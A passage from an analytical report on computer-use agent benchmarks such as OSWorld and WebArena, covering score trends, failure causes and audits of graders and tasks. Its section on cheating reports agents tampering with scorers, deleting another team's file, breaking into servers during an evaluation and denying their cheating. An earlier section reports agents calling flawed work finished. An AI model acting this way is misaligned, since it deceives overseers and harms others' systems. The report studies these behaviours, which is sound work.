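| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Screen, mouse and keyboard only; one run | Yutori |

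The first and last rows understate the improvement because their agents used different inputs. GPT-4 scored 12.24% using the accessibility tree, without seeing the screen, while agents that had only screenshots scored at most 5.80%. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots alone to work best in the long run. They were largely right, since Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% that way.

OSWorld's change of version in July 2025 complicates comparison with earlier scores. Until then, groups ran their own copies of the benchmark, and XLANG Lab complains in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that some even altered tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab repaired the tasks and began running submitted agents itself. Some evidence suggests that the repairs alone did not raise scores much. With 50 steps, Operator had scored 32.6% on the old version, and the closely related model that OpenAI offered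 to developers scored 31.3% on the new one. The two may not be exactly the same model, so the comparison is rough.

XLANG Lab did not repeat the human test on the repaired tasks. People who say that agents passed the human baseline are comparing agents' scores on the new version with students' scores on the old one. If the repairs also made the tasks easier for people, agents surpassed human performance later than the usual dates suggest.

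XLANG Lab reasonably described OSWorld as "far from saturated" in its announcement, when the best agent was at 84% of the human level. Agents reached the human level within five months.

When Steel checked its entries in October 2026, the highest score was still the 86.1% that Alibaba had reported for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 82.0% in September. Developers have started to report results on OSWorld 2.0 instead, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to TechRadar.

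### Months from release to the human baseline

The table below gives the time from each benchmark's release to the first confirmed score at or above the human baseline. For MiniWoB, this period runs from the release of Universe in December 2016 to CC-Net's score in February 2022, although the set of tasks grew in between.

| Benchmark | First best score as a share of the human score | Human level reached | Months after release |
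|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 35% | February 2022 | 62 |
| WebShop | 49% | By June 2025 | At most 35 |
| WebArena | 18% | Not confirmed | – |
| VisualWebArena | 18% | Not confirmed | – |
| OSWorld | 17% | October 2025 to April 2026 | 18 to 24 |
| AndroidWorld | 38% | Not confirmed | – |

OSWorld has a range because the time agents took to pass its human baseline depends on which results count. OSAgent passed the baseline after 18 months, but its developer had trained it on OSWorld's own machines and reported the score itself. The first agent to pass in XLANG Lab's tests did so after 20 months and needed ten attempts at each task. An agent that used code passed with one attempt per task after 22 months, and models using only the screen, mouse and keyboard did so after 24.

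The lag shortened from about five years to three years or less, and then to about two, but this covers only three benchmarks, and the people tested on each were different. On WebArena, the students tested by Zhou and colleagues completed 78% of their sample of tasks, while those tested by Xie and colleagues completed 88% of theirs. If OSWorld's human baseline had been ten points higher, agents in the official tests would have passed it in May 2026 instead of December 2025.

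A benchmark's lag depends partly on how hard its tasks are and partly on how close the field already was to solving them when it came out, which also helps explain why newer benchmarks have shorter lags. If OSWorld's 369 tasks had been released alongside Universe in December 2016, agents would still have needed the language models of 2025 to solve them, so the lag would have been about nine years. WebShop came out 21 months before OSWorld, but agents passed people on both within the same period of about ten months. The shorter lags therefore don't prove that progress sped up, though they are a good reason not to expect a new benchmark to last as long as MiniWoB did.

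### Why a low first score said little about the time left

Among the three benchmarks with a confirmed date, agents caught up with people soonest on OSWorld, where they started lowest. They took longer on WebShop, where they started highest relative to people. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they show that a low first score does not have to mean a long wait.

First scores depended heavily on the set-up. In *WebArena*, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, and it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. When they removed that instruction, its score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. In *VisualWebArena*, GPT-4 completed 7.25% of tasks from text alone and 12.75% when it also had captions for the images. A version of GPT-4 that could see the page, with a numbered box around each item it could click, completed 16.37%, more than twice the text-only score.

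Agents can also be fairly good at some kinds of tasks even when their average score is low. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o later in 2024, giving it both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, it completed 42% of OSWorld's operating-system tasks but only 6% of the office tasks. People scored between 70% and 75% in every category.

Long tasks can make an agent look much further from success than it is. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the agent has the same chance of getting each step right:

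| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

An agent that gets four out of five steps right completes only about 11% of ten-step tasks. Halving its error rate per step roughly triples that score. This is a simplified picture, because real agents can sometimes notice and undo a mistake, but it shows how steady improvement in the steps can produce a sudden rise in the score.

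Scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while nearly every task is out of reach, quickly while agents are learning tasks of middling difficulty, and slowly again when only the hardest or faulty tasks remain. A common formula for this is the logistic curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(t − t₀)</sup>),

where p is the share of tasks completed in month t, t₀ is the month in which it reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is.

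A straight line drawn through the slow early part of a logistic curve greatly overestimates how long agents will take to reach the human baseline. For example, the logistic curve through OSWorld scores of 12.24% in April 2024 and 90.2% in July 2026 has a growth rate (k) of about 0.155 per month. Extended backwards, it gives hypothetical scores of about 2.1% in April 2023 and 5.2% that October. A straight line through those two scores reaches the human baseline nearly eleven years after October 2023, while the curve reaches it in 25 months.

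A straight line drawn in January 2025 through the first OSWorld score and Operator's 38.1% would have predicted later scores surprisingly well. The line rises by about 2.9 points a month, which gives 61% for September 2025, 70% for December 2025 and 90% for July 2026. The actual scores in the table were 61.4%, 72.6% and 90.2%.

The straight-line forecast worked because both points were on the steep part of an S-curve, which is nearly straight, and because of some luck. With Operator's 50-step score of 32.6%, the line would have reached the human baseline around the middle of 2026 instead of in January. Outside the steep part, the line gives impossible scores, below zero before December 2023 and above 100% by November 2026. In April 2024 there was only one score, so a forecaster could not draw a line or know which part of the curve agents were on.

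Scores showed signs of reaching the slow upper part of the curve in 2026. Among models that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, the best official score rose by 17.5 points in the six months to April 2026, then by 5.6 points in the next three and a half months. Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong.

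### Other reasons the scores rose

Agents improved between 2024 and 2026, but they were also allowed more steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task, while most of the top entries on Yutori's list had 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, so about 20 points of its top score came from the extra steps. Even with 15 steps it did far better than any model of 2024, which means that most of the improvement came from better agents.

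Scaffolds also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% in Anthropic's test in November 2025. With scaffolds built by other companies and researchers, the same model reached 74.5% in February 2026 and 76.3% in April. The model could already beat the human baseline on a single attempt in November, but others took three months to demonstrate this. Anthropic also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from an official 72.1% to 78.5% a few months later by fixing a zoom tool and letting the model write more on each turn.

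Agent S3's score of 72.6% from December 2025 is hard to compare with a person's because the agent attempted each task ten times and then chose one attempt to submit. A similar version that made a single attempt scored 66.0%, below the human baseline. Repeated attempts are harmless on a virtual machine that resets each time, but an assistant working in a real email account could send another email with each attempt.

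Most official entries also come from a single run, so small differences between scores mean little. Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's official 72.1% is just below the human baseline and the 72.6% is just above it, but a second run could easily have reversed that.

Scoring only the final result makes agents look somewhat better than scoring their progress does. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these subgoals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld itself.

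The table of lags covers only benchmarks that people kept using. Developers train for popular benchmarks, build scaffolds for them and publish the results, which shortens the time agents take to match people. When a benchmark falls out of use, its last score can stay low even if current agents would do well on it. Of the five benchmarks here, only OSWorld is among the six on Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, which tracks current results. Someone would have to run a 2026 agent on the neglected benchmarks to find out whether their tasks are still hard.

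## Failure analyses and the skills that arrived unexpectedly

Scores over time show when agents improved, but not what they had been missing. To find that out, researchers read through failed attempts and sort them by cause. Xie and colleagues did this for OSWorld in 2024 and attributed failures to poor grounding and a lack of operational knowledge.

### The 2024 diagnosis

Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could see images. The most common error was inaccurate mouse clicks, which appeared in more than 75% of the failures. The agents often wrote a detailed, correct plan in their code comments, then clicked the wrong coordinates. One agent in Nike's online store clicked the "favourite" button instead of a product category and couldn't find its way back. Others kept missing a button and adjusting their aim until they ran out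 of steps.

The 75% counts every failed attempt that contained a bad click, including attempts that would have failed anyway. There seem to have been many of these, because GPT-4V's score rose only from 5.3% to 12.2% when it also received the accessibility tree, with the position and size of each element. If bad clicks had been the only problem in three-quarters of its failures, and the tree had fixed them all, the score would have been about 76%. The tree was too long and cluttered to fix every bad click, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

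The evidence about operational knowledge is harder to interpret. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, an agent was asked to reduce a photo's brightness in GIMP, an image editor. They wrote that the agent didn't know which menu to use and tried options at random. But the code they published shows it opening the Colors menu and looking for "Brightness-Contrast", which is the right command. It guessed the command's position by assuming that menu items were 28 pixels apart, and opened the dialogs for exposure and colour balance, among others. That looks more like a grounding failure. A better example of missing knowledge is Claude 3 Opus double-clicking a file to select it, which opens the file instead.

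Agents also failed more often after changes that people would barely notice. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their agent succeeded 51% of the time, then moved the window, shrank it or cluttered the screen with other programs. Success fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change. The agent could sometimes switch between windows but failed to maximise the one it needed.

Xie and colleagues thought agents were bad at simple edits, such as making the text on a slide bold, because the internet contains few detailed records of people operating software. Training on such records did help, as their explanation predicted, although typing had already become easy for a different reason.

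### Language models made typing easy

The 2017 World of Bits agent was much better at clicking than at tasks that needed a keyboard. Language models were better at the keyboard tasks than at clicking. They can write a whole word at once, and they were trained on many passages in which a name from one sentence reappears in another, so they can easily copy "Scottsdale" from an instruction into a box. Web pages also suit them because the code is text, and a password box usually has the word "password" somewhere near it.

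Izzeddin Gur, who had led the QWeb work, tested this with another group in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022). They took models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on MiniWoB demonstrations. Their agent completed 50% more tasks than the best earlier agent trained only on demonstrations, and used 192 times less data. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) skipped the extra training and put a handful of demonstrations in the model's prompt instead. The model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it before acting. This worked about as well as the best combination of demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which had needed tens of thousands of demonstrations per task.

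These results weaken the case that web tasks needed either huge numbers of demonstrations or carefully shaped rewards. Most of what the agents needed to know was already in ordinary text. But the agents read each page as code, so they didn't have to find buttons in a picture.

*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) measured typing and clicking separately. It used small web tasks that each tested one kind of action, and ran two agents on every task eight times. The agent natbot read pages as text, and SeeAct also saw screenshots.

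| Action | natbot | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 100% | 96% |
| Clicking | 74% | 72% |
| Selecting options | 100% | 70% |
| Finding information on a page | 53% | 34% |
| Filling in a form | 19% | 44% |

Some of the clicking failures came from the agents' limited tools and had little to do with aim. Li and Waldo attribute the trouble with sliders and switches to the agents' inability to drag or hover. A similar limit may have held back typing in 2017.

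An agent could also type the right letters but fail to complete a form. When Li and Waldo asked natbot to show orders from the USA, it searched for customers whose *names* matched "USA". SeeAct did well when the whole task was to click a link. But in a simulated shop, it failed all 13 times it had to choose the right link from a list of search results, a weakness that a benchmark of single actions would not have revealed.

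Because agents could type easily, they could also use commands instead of the graphical interface. CC-Net had failed MiniWoB's terminal task in 2022, but two years later a GPT-4V agent asked to extract the subtitles from a video opened a terminal and typed two correct commands for a video-processing program. Xie and colleagues found that agents did relatively well on tasks that people find hard but a command can do, such as recording processor use for 30 seconds. One agent trimmed a video with a command even though it was instructed to use GIMP.

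### Learning to click from pictures

Models trained mostly on text and photographs had little practice at turning "the Save button" into coordinates on a screenshot.

Training examples turned out to be easy to produce. A browser has the text and exact position of everything it draws, so a program can load a page, take a screenshot and save descriptions with matching coordinates, without anyone demonstrating a task. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on such data and tested it on phone, desktop and web screenshots. The model located 53% of the requested elements, compared with 16% for GPT-4V. Later that year, *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues) collected 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots.

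Xie and colleagues were therefore right that missing data was a large part of the problem. They had in mind records of people at work, but simpler data improved clicking, because an agent can learn where buttons are without examples of people using them.

Some apparent failures of aim have an even simpler cause: the model uses the wrong scale for its coordinates. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test with scientific software, analysed 168 attempts and found this error in 39. Suppose a button is at (1500, 900) on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. On a copy of the picture reduced to 1280 by 720, the same button is at (1000, 600). A model that gives the second pair has found the button, but its click lands 500 pixels too far left and 300 too high on the full-size screen. All 39 cases came from four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3. A line of code that converts the coordinates would fix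 most such misses.

A similar mismatch may have affected the 2024 results. When Xie and colleagues shrank the screenshots but still required full-size coordinates, GPT-4V did worse, and they suspected the difference in scale was the cause. Their 75% could therefore include some clicks on buttons the model had located correctly.

### From a few programs to many

The training experiments of 2022 had used about 60 hours of demonstrations for each task, which suggested that general computer use would require a great deal of human demonstration. In *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024), however, Anthropic reported that it had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model generalized to other software. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld using screenshots, about twice the score of the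 next-best model that also used screenshots.

Anthropic attributed much of this to counting pixels. Claude looked at a screenshot and worked out how far to move the cursor across and down, and the company said that training it to do this accurately was critical. This may explain why a few programs could be enough. Aiming at a button takes much the same skill in a calculator as in a spreadsheet, and learning to aim let the model use what it had already read about what most buttons do.

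This is a company's description of its own product, with no comparison to a model trained on more or different programs. The model also left most tasks undone, scoring 14.9%. The account is good evidence that skills spread further than the early environments suggested, but weak evidence of how far.

OSWorld-Pro, by Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, is a broader test, with 305 tasks covering 31 programs, 19 versions of Linux and 13 kinds of desktop. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model completed every feasible subgoal.

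| Model | Less common programs | Four or more programs at once | Unfamiliar Linux desktops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well on unfamiliar desktops as elsewhere, while MiniMax M3 nearly always failed on them. MiniMax M3 had scored 75.2% on OSWorld, which uses a single standard desktop, but scored 28.9% across all of OSWorld-Pro. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers have little commercial reason to train models on obscure versions of Linux. The strongest models could still use these desktops, though their developers may have trained them on a wider range than is publicly known.

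### Office work with almost no missed clicks

By December 2026 some agents no longer lost points to mouse and keyboard errors, at least in familiar office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, with no accessibility tree or direct access to the files. They also could not read a spreadsheet's contents from the page's code, because Office draws much of its interface as an image.

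GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit, so 98% is an average score, not the share of tasks finished perfectly. Two tasks that required following a drawn line accounted for most of the lost points. On the other 50, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%. Opus must have earned only about half the credit on those two tasks to average 98% overall.

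Five models, including Terra, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen was now the largest known cause of lost points, accounting for between 48% and 100% of them for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. An agent can select the right cell and still type a number that it misread two screens earlier.

The agents seldom noticed these mistakes, or at least seldom mentioned them. They were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation. Retrying would have helped only partly, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

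Artificial Analysis set out to build a benchmark for browser use but gave up because the top models were too good at it. It tried revising tasks until a model failed and removing shortcuts, among other changes, but found no fair way to separate the leading models. Its headline claim that browser-based office work is "solved" somewhat overstates the evidence. The tasks had clear briefs and checkable answers, and an assistant that misreads a figure and then reports the job as finished might still be unacceptable for accounting work.

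The same study also shows how little the agents needed the browser. Artificial Analysis repeated the tasks with the browser removed and tools for running code and viewing images in its place. The top models scored two to three points higher and cost much less:

| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

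On a separate set of long banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra and 90% cheaper for GPT-6 Luna. The early environments were designed as if the screen and mouse were the natural way for an agent to use a computer. Agents still need them for software that has no other interface. But an agent that can open the file directly has little reason to click through Excel, so many office jobs no longer required the mouse by the time agents had mastered it.

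### Why another benchmark still finds bad clicks

OSWorld-Pro, published three months earlier, reports less favorable results. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps in agents' attempts, and Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge new attempts in the same way. They report, among other results, the share of steps that moved the agent closer to a feasible subgoal.

| Model | Clicks | Dragging and moving the pointer | Keyboard |
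|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

MiniMax M3 often missed its target, for example by clicking beside the X when trying to close a window. Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely did. Strong models therefore clicked accurately in both studies, although the models differed. Artificial Analysis tested newer ones, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, in three popular office programs. The agents in OSWorld-Pro had to work on unfamiliar desktops and used more than three programs per task on average.

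The two studies also measured different things. Artificial Analysis scored the saved file, so an agent lost nothing if it missed a button, noticed and clicked again, whereas Wang and colleagues counted the missed click. An agent that misses one click in ten but always corrects it can earn full marks from Artificial Analysis even though only 90% of its clicks count as useful in OSWorld-Pro.

A click that makes no progress can still be reasonable, since the agent may have opened the wrong menu while looking for a command, as people do. GPT-5.6 Sol's keyboard steps were useful less often than those of any Claude model in the study, yet it completed more of the feasible subgoals (93.1%) and needed fewer steps for each. These ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because the judge was much less reliable than people at determining whether a step had made progress.

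Agents still click in the wrong place. *OS-Omni* (November 2026), a benchmark covering several operating systems, lists choosing a neighbouring button or the wrong cell among the common errors of agents that see only screenshots. The problem is most visible on crowded screens, such as dense office files and diagrams.

Dragging was harder than clicking for the World of Bits agent in 2017, and that part of the order of difficulty has surprisingly lasted. In the OSWorld-Pro results, all 14 models were still worse at moving and dragging the pointer than at clicking. A drag needs two correct points with the button held between them, while a click needs only one.

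### What held agents back once they could click

By 2026, better pointer control seems to have done more to save time than to rescue failed tasks, at least for strong models. Claude Opus 4.8's useful clicks rose by six points over Opus 4.7's and its useful pointer movements by 33 points, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate training. The average number of steps per task fell from 99 to 67, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%. If bad grounding had been the main thing holding agents back, that share should have risen much more. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

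In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Zihan Dong and colleagues looked directly at the causes of failure. After setting aside the attempts that benchmarks had scored wrongly or that the evidence left unclear, 122 genuine failures remained:

| Main cause | Share of genuine failures |
|---|---|
| Not checking results or not responding to feedback | 39.3% |
| Planning, including ignored requirements and repeated bad plans | 35.2% |
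| Carrying out the action, including poor grounding | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% |

The most common specific failure, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Poor grounding alone was the main cause in nine of the 122 cases.

The 75% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable, because Xie and colleagues counted every failure that contained an inaccurate click, while Dong and colleagues assigned each failure to its earliest decisive cause. Xie and colleagues also saw many repeated clicks, but treated them as a result of inaccurate clicking. An agent that misses a button and then clicks the same spot 20 times could therefore count as a clicking failure under the first system and a feedback failure under the second. Dong and colleagues' two AI judges agreed only moderately on causes, although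 people reviewed the cases where they disagreed.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suspected that agents could not recover from failure, which was probably closer to this later pattern than the OSWorld diagnosis was. To recover from a bad click, an agent has to notice that nothing happened, and many of the agents that Dong and colleagues studied did not. Grounding was an obstacle in 2024, but it improved quickly with a particular kind of training data, while agents have been slower to learn to check their work.

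Stronger models have also improved at this, though unevenly. Some of the subgoals in OSWorld-Pro were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each before moving on, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. But Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions in a task whose subgoals it eventually completed. On longer projects, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models fail at basic execution, and the types of error change as models improve.

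### Cheating on the grader

Early benchmark builders worried that a grader might reject good work or accept a lucky guess. They had less reason to worry about reward hacking, in which an agent works out how the grader operates and satisfies it without doing the task. Reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking by rewarding shortcuts that the designer did not intend.

In 2018, QWeb tended to submit forms immediately to avoid the penalty for extra steps, a crude early example of an agent exploiting a gap between the score and the task. Agents in 2026 have far more ways to exploit such gaps because they can read test files, run code and reason about how someone will judge their work.

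Xie and colleagues foresaw part of the danger. They warned that future agents might exploit software vulnerabilities or bypass CAPTCHAs, and admitted that their graders did little to check for harmful side effects. They saw no damaging behaviour in their experiments, which they attributed to the agents' limited abilities. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were giving reward hacking as a reason to check an agent's steps as well as its results, and cited an OpenAI security incident in which agents broke into another organisation's servers during an evaluation.

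The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figures are averages over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash and reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

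| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's fairly broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using, which could have been either careless or deliberate.

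The rates also measure what agents tend to do rather than what they can do. GPT-6.2 Astra may be able to find the shortcuts that Gemini 3.8 Flash takes. Training can discourage a model from using them, and a model may behave better when a task looks like a test.

Other experiments found much more cheating under different conditions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's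 cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat.

An agent's cheating rate when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. Cheating is also different from the 349 flawed office jobs that agents reported as done. An agent that misreads a number may believe its own report, whereas one that tampers with a scorer has usually understood the task well enough to avoid doing the work. A grader that checks only the final state can catch the misread number but may give the tampering full marks.

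## Audits of tasks, graders and human baselines

A score can be misleading even when no agent cheats and everyone reports it honestly. An instruction may have two reasonable readings, the answer key may be wrong, or a website may have changed since someone wrote the grading script. These faults can raise or lower a score, so a reader can't correct for them by adding a few points. To find them, researchers have checked benchmarks task by task and reviewed attempts that a grader marked as failures.

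### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

For Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, one author inspected every task and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the review's percentages reflect how often the two agreed. The review covered 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account, as most groups do.

| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Needs more than 20 steps | 12% |
| Needs more than 50 steps | 5% |
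| Needs only a terminal | 15% |
| Code can replace much of the work in the GUI | Another 30% |
| Depends on live websites | 10% |
| Has serious errors | 10% |

The step counts come from *OSWorld-Human* (2025), for which two computer science graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each task. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps. The median is six, which is enough to fill the background of an open picture with green. One of the longest tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

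Agents sometimes used code even when their scaffold had no tool for running it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to collect contact details into a table. An agent labelled "GUI only" may therefore not have done the work with the mouse.

Many instructions were ambiguous. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides the box belongs to a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only its top box. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous. The other guessed that it meant the text in the top box, which was what the grader checked for.

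Epoch AI suggested that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, since people completed 72%. The share could be higher, because people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly, as the second reviewer did. The 28% figure is an upper limit only on the tasks people failed because of ambiguity.

Some graders were too lax. In one task, a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet starts at 260%, and the grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

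Other graders were too strict. A car-rental task gives only the dates, but the grader also requires noon as the time on both days. In another task, the answer key seems to be wrong. It lists a price of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

Some faulty tasks can still be passed. In *OSWorld-Human*, two students eventually got a passing score on all 369 tasks, but they could consult published solutions and the benchmark's answer files. An agent may also pass a faulty task if it happens to produce the result the grader checks for, or if training on similar tasks has taught it what the grader accepts.

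An error rate of 10% is not unusual. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those for agents. The true rates may be lower, since the auditor also raised false alarms. On one benchmark, 58% to 71% of its findings matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently, though the maintainers' list of faults was incomplete.

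### The July 2025 repair

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

Some websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, so the team updated the graders and moved some tasks to similar sites. Other graders had rejected valid answers. For example, an agent asked to double-space two paragraphs can reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone. The team had also marked some tasks as impossible because it hadn't thought of a solution, so an agent that changed the background of a code editor by installing an extension was marked as failing.

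XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI describes a larger revision that updated most instructions too, and says another 10% have changed since.

Scores on the two versions moved in opposite directions, according to figures in the blog post *Checking in on AI-2027*:

| System | Original OSWorld | Repaired OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 38% | 31% |
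| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 36% |

Operator went from ten points ahead of the other model to five points behind it. The repair was probably not the only cause, because XLANG Lab ran both models with its own scaffolds, and Operator had 200 steps in the earlier test but 100 in the later one. With 50 steps in both versions, its score fell by only about one point. Whatever the causes, adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot convert an old OSWorld score into a new one.

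Shortly before the repair, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They estimated that this had lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points. That looks like an upper limit, because the agent would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have completed all 13 tasks. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the loss would be about 3.5 points.

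Zhu and colleagues found faults in WebArena that raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. One grader accepted any answer that contained the right words, even if the agent had added irrelevant information. For some questions with no valid answer, an agent could pass by giving an empty reply.

### Rechecking recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* began its audit with 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they agreed. When the two groups disagreed, a majority vote decided the label.

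| Benchmark | Failures checked | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

AssistantBench consists of questions that agents answer by searching the open web. Its broken tasks involved search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to keep out bots. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The OSWorld attempts used the repaired version of the benchmark, so the repair had not removed all the faults.

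The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10% to 22%. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewers checked, the share they called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so their audit can't show how often graders pass bad work.

In 56 of the 122 genuine failures (46%), the agent got stuck. Of these agents, 36 kept repeating an action that had no effect, and 20 kept returning to a plan that didn't work. Only eight agents failed mainly because they stopped too early, and four because they skipped or botched a check of the result. In this sample, the "verification" problems were mostly failures to react to what was on the screen.

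Grading errors can also distort comparisons between set-ups. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed attempts by GPT-5.5 that had been graded as failures on a set of 165 WebArena tasks. In each of four set-ups, they found 9 to 14 successes that the grader had missed. Correcting these raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In one comparison, raising the step limit from 15 to 25 seemed to lower the agent's score from 29.7% to 26.1%. After the corrections, the scores were 35.2% and 34.5%, a difference of one task.

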